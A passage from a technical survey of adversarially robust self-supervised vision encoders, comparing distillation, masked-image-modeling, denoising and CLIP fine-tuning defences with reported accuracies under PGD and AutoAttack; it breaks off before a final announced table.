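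They first tested this without attacks, using WideResNet-34-10 for both teacher and student. A self-supervised teacher with 70.9% accuracy produced a student with 64.9%, while a supervised teacher with 80.9% produced a student with 80.4%. To control for the difference in teacher accuracy, they trained a weaker supervised teacher with 70.0% accuracy. Its student reached 71.7%, so the teacher's training task matters apart from its accuracy.

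They then placed a projector, similar to SimCLR's projection head, between the student's features and the matching loss. The student of the self-supervised teacher now reached 73.1%, higher than the teacher. Its projected output had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the teacher's features, but its features before the projector had a similarity of only 0.19. The projector can learn much of the mapping to the teacher's features, so the student's own features can differ from the teacher's. Linear probing uses the student's own features and discards the projector.

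The next runs added adversarial training. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under GAMA, the faster substitute for AutoAttack. The last column shows robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy.

| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Projector | Student, clean | Student, robust | Share surviving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 70.85% | 0% | No | 50.71% | 24.63% | 49% |
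| Self-supervised | 70.85% | 0% | Yes | 57.51% | 24.10% | 42% |
| Supervised, robust (TRADES) | 59.88% | 25.89% | No | 54.86% | 27.17% | 50% |

The projector raised standard accuracy by 6.8 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy, so it made the features more useful but not more robust. Matching the student's class scores to those of a classifier trained on the teacher had a similar effect, with 54.5% standard and 23.2% robust accuracy.

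The TRADES teacher was 11 points less accurate than the self-supervised one, yet its student was 4 points more accurate. Addepalli and colleagues take this as further evidence that the teacher's task should match the student's. But the TRADES teacher was trained on adversarial images as well as with labels, and robust features may be easier for a robust student to copy. The student's similarity to the TRADES teacher was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the self-supervised teacher. Testing a supervised teacher without robustness would have separated the two explanations. The mismatch between tasks also can't account for most of the lost accuracy, since the student without a projector fell 20 points below its teacher with attacks but only 6 points below it without them.

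### ProFeAT's losses and augmentation

ProFeAT reuses the projection head from the teacher's SimCLR training. It attaches a frozen copy to each network and applies DeACL's two terms both to the features (*f*) and to the projected output (*p*):

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell\in\{f,p\}}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(T_\ell(x),S_\ell(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{sim}\big(S_\ell(x),S_\ell(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

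Here *T* and *S* are the outputs of the teacher and student at each layer, *x̃* is the perturbed image, and β is 8. The attack also works on both layers:

$$\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(T_p(x),S_p(\tilde{x})\big)+\mathrm{sim}\big(S_f(x),S_f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

It pushes the student's projected output away from the teacher's, and the student's features away from their own values on the clean image.

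Freezing the projector prevents a trivial solution in which its outputs collapse. This collapse occurred when both networks shared a trainable projector, and the student's standard accuracy was 53.4%, no better than without a projector. Adding a new trainable projector to the student alone gave 63.1% standard and 26.6% robust accuracy. ProFeAT's frozen projector gave 61.1% and 27.4%, trading some standard accuracy for robustness.

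The teacher receives images weakly augmented with padding and a small random crop. The student's images also go through AutoAugment, which applies strong colour and geometric changes. This is meant to expose the student to more varied attacks while keeping the teacher's targets easy to match. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the student's strong augmentation. Using strong augmentation for both networks gave 60.8% standard and 27.2% robust accuracy, and switching the teacher to weak augmentation added only 0.3 and 0.2 points.

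DeACL's collapse under strong augmentation may not contradict this result, because DeACL's test used SimCLR's tight crops, while AutoAugment followed by a slight crop usually leaves most of the object in view. The larger network may also help.

Addepalli and colleagues added ProFeAT's parts to DeACL separately and together, again with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|
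| DeACL | 52.9% | 24.7% |
| With projector | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| With new augmentation | 52.8% | 27.1% |
| With projector and augmentation | 62.0% | 26.9% |
| With projector, augmentation and new attack (ProFeAT) | 61.1% | 27.4% |

The projector mainly raised standard accuracy, and the augmentation mainly raised robust accuracy. With both, ProFeAT scored about a point higher than supervised TRADES under AutoAttack on this network. On the smaller ResNet-18, the benefit depends on the dataset. With the same teacher on CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 80.1% standard accuracy and 48.2% under AutoAttack, while ProFeAT reached 81.7% and 47.0%.

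### What the teacher and the smoothness term contribute

The self-supervised teacher has 0% robust accuracy, so copying its features on clean images can't explain the student's robustness. A simple reading is that the smoothness term provides the robustness and the teacher provides the usefulness. If so, a better teacher should raise the student's standard accuracy without greatly changing the share of correct answers that survive an attack. Addepalli and colleagues varied the length of the teacher's training, which allows a test:

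| Teacher's epochs | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Student, GAMA | Share surviving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.7% | 49.4% | 20.9% | 42% |
| 200 | 65.4% | 56.2% | 24.2% | 43% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 59.6% | 26.8% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 70.9% | 61.1% | 27.4% | 45% |

The student's robust accuracy rose by almost a third, but mostly because it classified more clean images correctly. The robust TRADES teacher in the earlier runs likewise added only a point to the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

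Teachers trained with different self-supervised methods can produce students with similar standard accuracy but different robustness. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* compared DeACL students of five kinds of teacher on CIFAR-10. The student of a MoCo v2 teacher had 80.6% standard accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 80.9% and 41.3% for the student of a Barlow Twins teacher, which uses no negatives. Neither teacher was trained on adversarial examples, so some ordinary features must be easier than others for a student to reproduce smoothly. The paper suggests that contrastive teachers produce more robust students. Addepalli and colleagues did not find this pattern on CIFAR-100, where students of the non-contrastive methods BYOL and SimSiam were as robust as those of the contrastive methods SimCLR and MoCo v3. Barlow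 Twins again gave the least robust student.

A smoothness term is also not enough by itself. Addepalli and colleagues applied the matching term only to the projected output and the smoothness term only to the features. The student reached 59.7% standard accuracy but 1.4% robust accuracy. Increasing β did not fix this. At β = 10, standard accuracy was 31.3% and robust accuracy was 7.8%. At β = 100, the features collapsed and standard accuracy fell to 8.2%.

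Cosine similarity may explain how features can be smooth but still fragile. Suppose an encoder gives cats the features (10, 1) and dogs the features (10, −1). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so an attack that turns one into the other barely changes the smoothness term. A projector or a linear classifier can still distinguish the classes by the second number. In line with this explanation, adding a smoothness term to the projected output as well restored robust accuracy to 26.5%, which suggests that smoothness helps when it applies to the differences a classifier will use.

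Addepalli and colleagues also tried a smoothness term that compares the perturbed image's features with the teacher's clean features, instead of the student's own, at both layers. Changing the reference this way raised standard accuracy from 61.1% to 65.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 27.4% to 22.4%. Most of the robustness remained, so its main source is training on attacked images.

### DINO and DINOv2 as teachers

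Stage one is the costly part for a large encoder, and developers can skip it by starting from a published one. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) applied DeACL to a DINO vision transformer, using ImageNet for stage two. They then froze the student, trained linear classifiers on other datasets and attacked at a radius of 8/255:

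| Dataset | Clean | Attack on the features | PGD through the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

The original DINO encoder scored at most 1% under either attack. DeACL made the features much harder to disrupt, but attacks on the classifier's decision still nearly always succeeded on CIFAR images. The pattern was the same for segmentation on the PASCAL VOC dataset, where the overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.51 on clean images, 0.30 under the feature attack and 0.02 under an attack on the segmentation itself.

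Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the ImageNet images in stage two and the CIFAR test images. The better result on STL-10 supports this, because its images come from ImageNet. But they also trained at a radius of 4/255, half the test radius, and by their description attacked the original encoder, whereas DeACL attacks the student as it changes. Using a vision transformer does not itself explain the failure, because Addepalli and colleagues ran DeACL on one of the same size with an ImageNet teacher, trained the student at 8/255 and measured 17.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

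More recent work on DINOv2 also points to the radius. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, fine-tuned it on ImageNet for two epochs, with a frozen copy *f*₀ of the original encoder as the teacher:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

Without the constraint, the objective is the loss that FARE uses on CLIP. The constraint limits how far the features of a clean image may move, and ρ sets the limit. A small extra network gives each image a penalty weight, which training raises when the features move beyond the limit and lowers when they are within it.

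Khodabandeh and colleagues tested the base-sized DINOv2 with a fixed ImageNet classifier and APGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size:

| Method | Training radius | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE's loss | 4/255 | 78.3% | 44.0% | 6.5% |
| LORE | 4/255 | 80.2% | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| FARE's loss | 8/255 | 69.4% | 44.1% | 16.0% |
| LORE | 8/255 | 80.5% | 48.5% | 21.8% |

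Here the attacks did go through the classifier, so the two-stage approach can make a DINO-type encoder substantially more robust. But training at 4/255 gave little protection at 8/255, which probably explains part of DeACL's failure on DINO.

LORE improved both standard and robust accuracy, even though improving one usually lowers the other. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that without LORE's constraint, large perturbations damaged the clean features early in fine-tuning. The unconstrained encoder may not have had time to recover in only two epochs, so longer training might narrow LORE's lead.

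Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, left DINOv2's weights unchanged. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector, called a token, and they added ten learned tokens to this sequence. They trained these tokens so that both clean and perturbed images would produce the original encoder's clean features, which took about 200 steps with eight images each. For the base-sized encoder, ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.9% to 46.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%. However, the attacks targeted the original encoder without the tokens, so these results don't show that the network resists an attacker who knows the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to design a stronger attack.

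## Masked image modeling and adversarial robustness

Masked image modeling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image instead of matching views or copying a teacher. Most methods use a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. If the mask *M* is 1 for hidden pixels and 0 for visible ones, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ D\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x\odot(1-M)))\odot M,\ x\odot M\big)$$

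where *f* is the encoder, *g* is a decoder that turns features back into an image, and *D* is a distance such as the mean squared error. Multiplying by *M* limits the loss to the hidden pixels. MAE (masked autoencoder), the starting point for most methods in this area, hides 75% of the patches. A 224-by-224 photograph has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so MAE's encoder receives 49 of them and the decoder predicts the other 147. Developers then discard the decoder and usually fine-tune the encoder with labels.

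Masked image modeling gives no direct reason to expect adversarial robustness. It trains the network to cope with missing patches, whereas an attacker makes small changes to every patch.

### Predicting pixels or tokens

What a model is trained to predict affects how fragile the resulting classifier is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared three masked methods on the same base-sized vision transformer (ViT-B). MAE predicts raw pixel values. BEiT and PeCo predict tokens. A separate network assigns each patch an entry from a fixed codebook, and the transformer predicts the entry for each masked patch. PeCo's codebook is designed to reflect what a patch shows rather than its exact pixels.

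After 800 epochs of masked pretraining, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each network on clean ImageNet images for 100 epochs and attacked the classifier:

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
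| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

None of these networks is robust in the usual sense, since ImageNet tests normally use a radius of 4/255 and AutoAttack defeats all of them at 1/255. Under PGD at 0.5/255, MAE was clearly the most fragile, with about half the accuracy of the token-based methods.

Huang and colleagues explain this in terms of frequency. A network that predicts pixels has to reproduce fine texture and noise, so it learns to rely on the medium and high frequencies that carry them. Adversarial perturbations of natural photographs lie mostly in the same range, so they disrupt the frequencies MAE depends on.

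Two measurements fit this account. When Huang and colleagues filtered out the higher frequencies, MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks, and its classification loss was also more sensitive to changes at those frequencies. But fine-tuning may also contribute. Under attack, MAE's features shifted much more than those of BEiT and PeCo, but only in the last three layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to change these layers most when the pretraining task was to reconstruct pixels, and they note that MAE often uses higher learning rates for its pretrained layers.

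Changing MAE's training target tests the explanation more directly. Huang and colleagues added a second loss that compares the features a small pretrained transformer extracts from the reconstruction and from the original. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, while standard accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. This supports their explanation, although the small transformer's features also carry information from its own training. Keeping the pixel target and attacking the visible patches during pretraining did no better, with accuracy of 8.4% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

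Their main proposal leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a learned pattern to the medium and high frequencies of each test image. The defence chooses one of 1,000 patterns, each trained with labels for one cluster of images. At a perturbation size of 1/255, MAE's accuracy rose to 69.3% under PGD but only to 15.9% under AutoAttack. Part of this gap arises because the step that chooses the pattern blocks gradients. With a version that lets gradients through, accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack.

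### Removing noise instead of filling gaps

Noisy image modeling, from You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, replaces the mask with random noise:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ D\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x+\sigma n)),\ x\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The parameter σ sets the strength of the noise. You et al. argue that this task makes the features insensitive to noise, because the decoder has to recover the same image from noisy features as from clean ones. But insensitivity to random noise gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. After ordinary fine-tuning, a noise-pretrained MAE had 0.31% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 0.25% for the standard MAE, and both had 0% under AutoAttack.

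Their defence, De³, therefore keeps the decoder and uses it at test time:

1. Add strong random noise to the incoming image.
2. Pass the result through the pretrained encoder and decoder to remove the noise.
3. Classify the restored image with a separate network, fine-tuned with labels on restored images.

The added noise is far larger than the perturbation. It has a standard deviation of 70 or 140 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker can change each value by at most 4. The noise should drown out the perturbation, so that the decoder removes both together. You and colleagues also tried the same idea with masking, by hiding patches of the test image and letting MAE fill them in:

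| Pretraining | Step added at test time | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MAE | Hide and restore 75% of patches | 45.0% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| Noise | None | 82.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Noise | Add and remove noise, σ = 70 | 78.7% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| Noise | Add and remove noise, σ = 140 | 70.7% | 39.8% | 33.7% |

The robustness comes from the extra step at test time, not from the encoder's features. Because pretraining used many noise levels, a defender can trade standard accuracy for robustness by changing the noise level σ, without retraining. The masked version did much worse, but the comparison may not be entirely fair, since You and colleagues mention fine-tuning on restored images only for the noise models.

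You et al. describe their attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker can see the network, and they use the version of AutoAttack made for randomized defences, which averages gradients over repeated random draws. This implies that the attacks could follow gradients through the decoder, which matters because an attack that ignored the decoder would be a weak test of this defence. Their main experiments do not include an attack designed for De³, such as a search for perturbations that survive the denoising, so the 33.7% could fall under a more specialized attack.

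Masked autoencoders can also detect and repair attacked images. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (2023) does this using MAE's reconstruction loss, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) continues this line of work. Like De³, these methods act at test time, so they don't make the encoder's own features robust.

A different use of noise gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain radius. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has *p*_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

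$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.64.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, pretrained encoders on noisy images with 75% of the patches hidden, then fine-tuned them on labeled noisy images. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label won't change under any perturbation within a given radius. On ImageNet, their large model reached 73.6% at a radius of 0.5, 64.6% at 1.0 and 27.5% at 3.0. An earlier system with a separate denoiser and classifier reached 71.1%, 54.3% and 13.1% at the same radii, with almost three times as many parameters.

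These guarantees don't cover the usual ℓ∞ attack. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius here. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the systems differ in size, design and fine-tuning.

### MIMIR: restoring clean images from attacked ones

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, replaced random noise with an attack. Their method hides 75% of the patches and perturbs the visible ones with a single gradient step that raises the reconstruction error. The decoder then has to produce the clean image. With *z* = *f*(*x* + δ) as the features of the perturbed input, the training loss is

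$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\mathrm{MSE}}\big(x,\,g(z)\big)+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much the features reveal about the perturbed input, and λ is 10⁻⁵.

The basic argument is that the features act as a bottleneck. The decoder needs information about the clean image *x* but has no use for the perturbation δ, so training should discard δ. To justify the penalty, Xu and colleagues assume that *x* and δ are independent and write

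$$I(x+\delta,z)=I(x,z)+I(\delta,z)$$

Accurate reconstruction keeps *I*(*x*, *z*) high, so lowering the total should mainly reduce *I*(δ, *z*), the information about the perturbation. But the attack computes δ from *x*, so the two are not independent, and this equation can fail even when they are. For example, if *x* and δ are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1 and *z* is their sum, the left side is 1.5 bits and the right side is 1 bit.

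Xu and colleagues also show that a classifier must often label the attacked image and its reconstruction differently when mutual information is low. With ten equally common classes, zero mutual information makes the labels differ 90% of the time. If the attacked image is mislabeled, the reconstruction's different label may still be wrong, since random guessing would produce the same rate of disagreement. Training also replaces mutual information, which is hard to estimate, with a simpler measure of statistical dependence. These arguments therefore motivate the penalty but do not prove that it works.

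The experiments show a modest benefit. Xu and colleagues pretrained a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet in several ways, adversarially fine-tuned it for 100 epochs and tested it at 4/255:

| Pretraining | Attack steps in fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Supervised, clean images | 1 | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 1 | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 1 | 71.0% | 37.2% |
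| MIMIR without the penalty | 2 | 70.0% | 36.9% |
| MIMIR | 2 | 70.8% | 38.2% |

Ordinary MAE pretraining added 4.2 points of robust accuracy, and MIMIR added another 1.6. With two attack steps, the penalty added 1.3 points. With only one step, the version without the penalty fell to 19.3% because fine-tuning overfitted to the weak attack.

Better fine-tuning mattered more than any of these choices. Using two steps of APGD instead of PGD raised MIMIR's result to 42.9%, and extending fine-tuning to 300 epochs raised it to 46.1%.

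With MIMIR, the base-sized network reached 76.3% standard accuracy and 54.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. An earlier network of the same design, also fine-tuned for 300 epochs with two-step APGD, reached 74.1% and 50.3%. The gap in AutoAttack accuracy was much smaller for two other designs. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, scored 48.8% with MIMIR, compared with 48.6% for the earlier result. Swin-B, a hierarchical transformer, scored 55.9% compared with 56.2%, although MIMIR used half as many fine-tuning epochs.

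On CIFAR-10, the apparent gain was much larger. ViT-S scored 26.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255 when adversarially trained from random weights and 53.2% after MIMIR pretraining. But ordinary MAE pretraining gave 50.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on attacked images. The 26.2% baseline was also weak, since Luo and colleagues measured 46.2% for a supervised ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues used five million generated images in their CIFAR-10 experiments too, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of RoCL or DynACL.

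They also tested the fine-tuned networks with two attacks designed against MIMIR. Adding the mutual information term to PGD lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and attacking the features was much less effective than ordinary PGD.

### AEMIM: harder inputs for better accuracy

*AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also trains the network to restore clean images from perturbed ones, but mainly to improve accuracy on clean images and transfer to other tasks. Training gives equal weight to ordinary MAE reconstruction and reconstruction from perturbed images, with separate normalization layers for each. The attack takes two steps at a radius of 2/255 and moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean image. When the attack instead targeted the reconstruction loss directly, the network became much better at restoring perturbed images than clean ones, suggesting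 that the extra task was crowding out the original one.

With ViT-B, AEMIM reached 83.8% standard accuracy on ImageNet after 800 epochs. MAE reached 83.6% after 1,600 epochs but used about 13% less computation. The gain was larger on unusual images such as sketches and corrupted photographs, where the average score rose from 41.8% to 44.0%.

Training on perturbed inputs doesn't always raise standard accuracy. Qi and Shah list 83.1% for an MAE trained with a one-step attack and 83.5% for the same network trained without it. They also describe AdPE, which perturbs each patch's position information, making it harder to fill gaps by copying from neighbouring patches. It reached 84.4%, half a point above its baseline.

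AEMIM's effect on robustness was small. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.002 (about 0.5/255) was 16.0%, compared with 11.9% for MAE. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, it did slightly worse than MAE. Xiang and colleagues discard the normalization layers for perturbed images after pretraining. This may remove some robustness, as using only the layers for clean images did in ACL.

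### Pretraining, fine-tuning and equal cost

MIMIR's robustness depends on adversarial fine-tuning. After only five epochs of fine-tuning on clean ImageNet images, a ViT-S pretrained with MIMIR scored 0.20% under PGD, and one pretrained with MAE scored 0.02%. MIMIR's encoder may still have been robust immediately after pretraining, since Addepalli and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning erased the robustness of a supervised adversarially trained network. Testing the frozen encoder with a linear classifier would be more informative.

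With adversarial fine-tuning, five or ten epochs gave MIMIR nearly the same accuracy as 100. Xu and colleagues conclude that pretraining accounts for most of the final performance. The result after clean fine-tuning suggests a narrower conclusion, which is that pretraining supplies features that adversarial training can quickly make robust. Ordinary masked pretraining does much of this too, as You and colleagues found when they adversarially trained ViT-B for 20 epochs:

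| Starting point | Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Adversarial training | 57.0% | 19.5% |
| MAE | Adversarial training | 69.7% | 34.6% |
| Noise pretraining | Adversarial training | 69.3% | 34.8% |
| Noise pretraining | De³, σ = 140 | 70.7% | 33.7% |

You et al. chose 20 epochs so that adversarial training would take about as long as fine-tuning for De³. With that schedule, the two defences performed similarly, and noise pretraining was almost no better than MAE as a starting point. The low score from random weights is partly due to the short schedule, since even the smaller ViT-S reached 31.4% after 100 epochs in the MIMIR experiments. The run from random weights also had no equivalent of the 800 epochs of pretraining.

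The same problem affects MIMIR's comparison with no pretraining. For ViT-S on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report 61 hours for MIMIR pretraining on four A6000 graphics cards and 46 hours for 300 epochs of fast one-step adversarial training. At that speed, the 100 epochs of fine-tuning in the ablation take about 15 hours, so the pretrained network trained for roughly five times as long as the one without pretraining. To compare them at equal training time, the network without pretraining would need about 500 epochs.

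MIMIR and MAE can be compared more fairly, because their reported pretraining times are 61 and 60 hours. The similarity is surprising, since an attack step adds a forward and backward pass through the network. AEMIM, which takes two attack steps and trains on both clean and perturbed images, needs 2.3 times as long per epoch as MAE. If MIMIR uses more computation than its reported time suggests, some of its 1.6-point advantage over MAE may come from that extra computation.

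Pretraining can still save time compared with using a strong attack throughout training. For ViT-B, 300 epochs of 10-step adversarial training take 451 hours. MIMIR pretraining takes 113 hours, and following it with 100 epochs of the same adversarial training would bring the total to about 263 hours. However, MIMIR's best result with ViT-B used 300 epochs of fine-tuning after pretraining.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets with limited training data, then tested them on clean images, common corruptions and three kinds of attack. Supervised pretraining on large datasets gave the best results overall with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, but adversarially pretrained networks were clearly better when fine-tuning used less computation. These results do not favour masked pretraining as a starting point, though the evidence is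 limited because only four of the 40 networks used self-supervised pretraining on images alone, including MAE. The adversarially pretrained networks had all used ImageNet labels, so it remains unclear whether label-free pretraining such as MIMIR could also reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning.

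## Adversarially robust CLIP encoders

CLIP takes its training targets from captions rather than from other views or hidden patches. Many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder as their only source of visual information, so an attack on the encoder can disrupt all of them.

### How an attack breaks zero-shot classification

For a batch of *N* image–caption pairs, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the features that CLIP's image encoder *f* gives image *i* and those that its text encoder *g* gives caption *j*. The loss is

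$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for picking each image's caption out of the batch, and the second is the same for picking each caption's image. This loss is InfoNCE with a caption as the positive instead of a second view of the image. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of about 32,000.

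For zero-shot classification, a user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and *s*ₖ is the image's similarity to the text for class *k*. The attacker leaves the text alone and perturbs the image to raise the cross-entropy for the true class *y*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)/\tau}}$$

Small differences in similarity determine CLIP's prediction. Suppose a cat photograph has similarity 0.28 with the text for "cat" and 0.24 with the text for "dog". At a temperature of 0.01, the cat's probability is 98%. If an attack changes these values to 0.22 and 0.27, it falls below 1%. Real attacks can lower similarity much further. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured an average similarity of 0.285 between ImageNet photographs and the text for their own class, and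 an attack lowered it to 0.120.

CLIP has no useful resistance to adversarial perturbations. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of CLIP on 14 datasets at a radius of only 1/255, and average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 0.05% under AutoAttack.

Defending a zero-shot classifier is harder than defending an ordinary one because the defender trains the encoder once, before users choose the classes, while the attacker knows the classes and the correct label. A training objective that protects only the classes seen in training is therefore not enough.

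### Class names or the original features

Most defences fine-tune a finished CLIP encoder on attacked images for a short time. They differ mainly in what stands in for the label.

TeCoA, the earliest of these methods, fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet to lower the cross-entropy above on images perturbed to raise it. The text encoder stays frozen, so its features for the 1,000 class names act as a fixed classifier, and the method is in effect supervised adversarial training.

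FARE uses neither labels nor text. Its targets are the features that the original encoder *f*₀ gives the clean image:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

DeACL uses a similar loss but starts from an image-only teacher. Because FARE keeps the features close to the original ones, developers can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the other parts.

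In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14), with training and attacks at 4/255. The table also includes their own method, CARE.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
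| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CARE | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet's class names, was 11 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet, but this lead disappeared on the other datasets. On those datasets, TeCoA lost 19 points of standard accuracy and FARE lost 12, so FARE's main advantage is that it preserves more of CLIP's original performance. But FARE's robustness degrades more beyond the training radius. When both methods were trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA scored 27.0% on the other datasets and FARE scored 20.5%.

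CARE trains two copies of the encoder in parallel, one with the FARE loss and one with the TeCoA loss. On clean images, the FARE copy also learns to match the TeCoA copy's class similarities, and the TeCoA copy learns to match the FARE copy's features. The final encoder is a running average of both sets of weights. On the 13 other datasets, it was more robust than either copy, which scored 28.4% and 33.3%. The benefit was less clear on the smaller ViT-B/32, where CARE gained 2.6 points over TeCoA on unseen datasets but lost 3.2 on ImageNet.

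Some fine-tuning methods keep class names but change how training uses them. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations aimed at one template often fail against a fuller description. In a test on six kinds of animal, every perturbation lowered the image's similarity to "a photo of a" plus the class name, but only 64.8% also lowered its similarity to a set of descriptions written by a language model. Their method, SAFT, perturbs images to lower their average similarity to several such descriptions, and improves average robust accuracy on 15 unseen datasets by at least 3.85%.

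TGA-ZSR adds a loss on the image regions that the class text highlights. Its results show why these methods need testing against strong attacks. In Xing and colleagues' experiments at 1/255, it scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a clear case of gradient masking. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it with ten attack steps at 4/255 instead of two at 1/255, it reached 23.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The weak training attack may have caused the masking.

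A defender can also leave the encoder unchanged and alter each test image, as Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) do in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, but specially designed attacks have defeated earlier defences of that kind.

### Captions instead of class names

AdvFLYP, the method that Xing and colleagues propose, goes back to CLIP's original task. It fine-tunes the image encoder on a million image–caption pairs from the web and solves

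$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_N\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)\right]$$

where *t*ᵢ is the caption of image *i*. The attacker chooses all the perturbations in a batch together, because every image is also a negative for the other captions. The full version adds two penalties. One keeps the perturbed image's features close to those of its clean copy and to those the original encoder gives the same perturbed image, and the other does the same for the matching probabilities.

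AdvFLYP changes both the loss and the data, and the paper's ablations let readers separate their effects. The table shows ViT-B/32's average accuracy on 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

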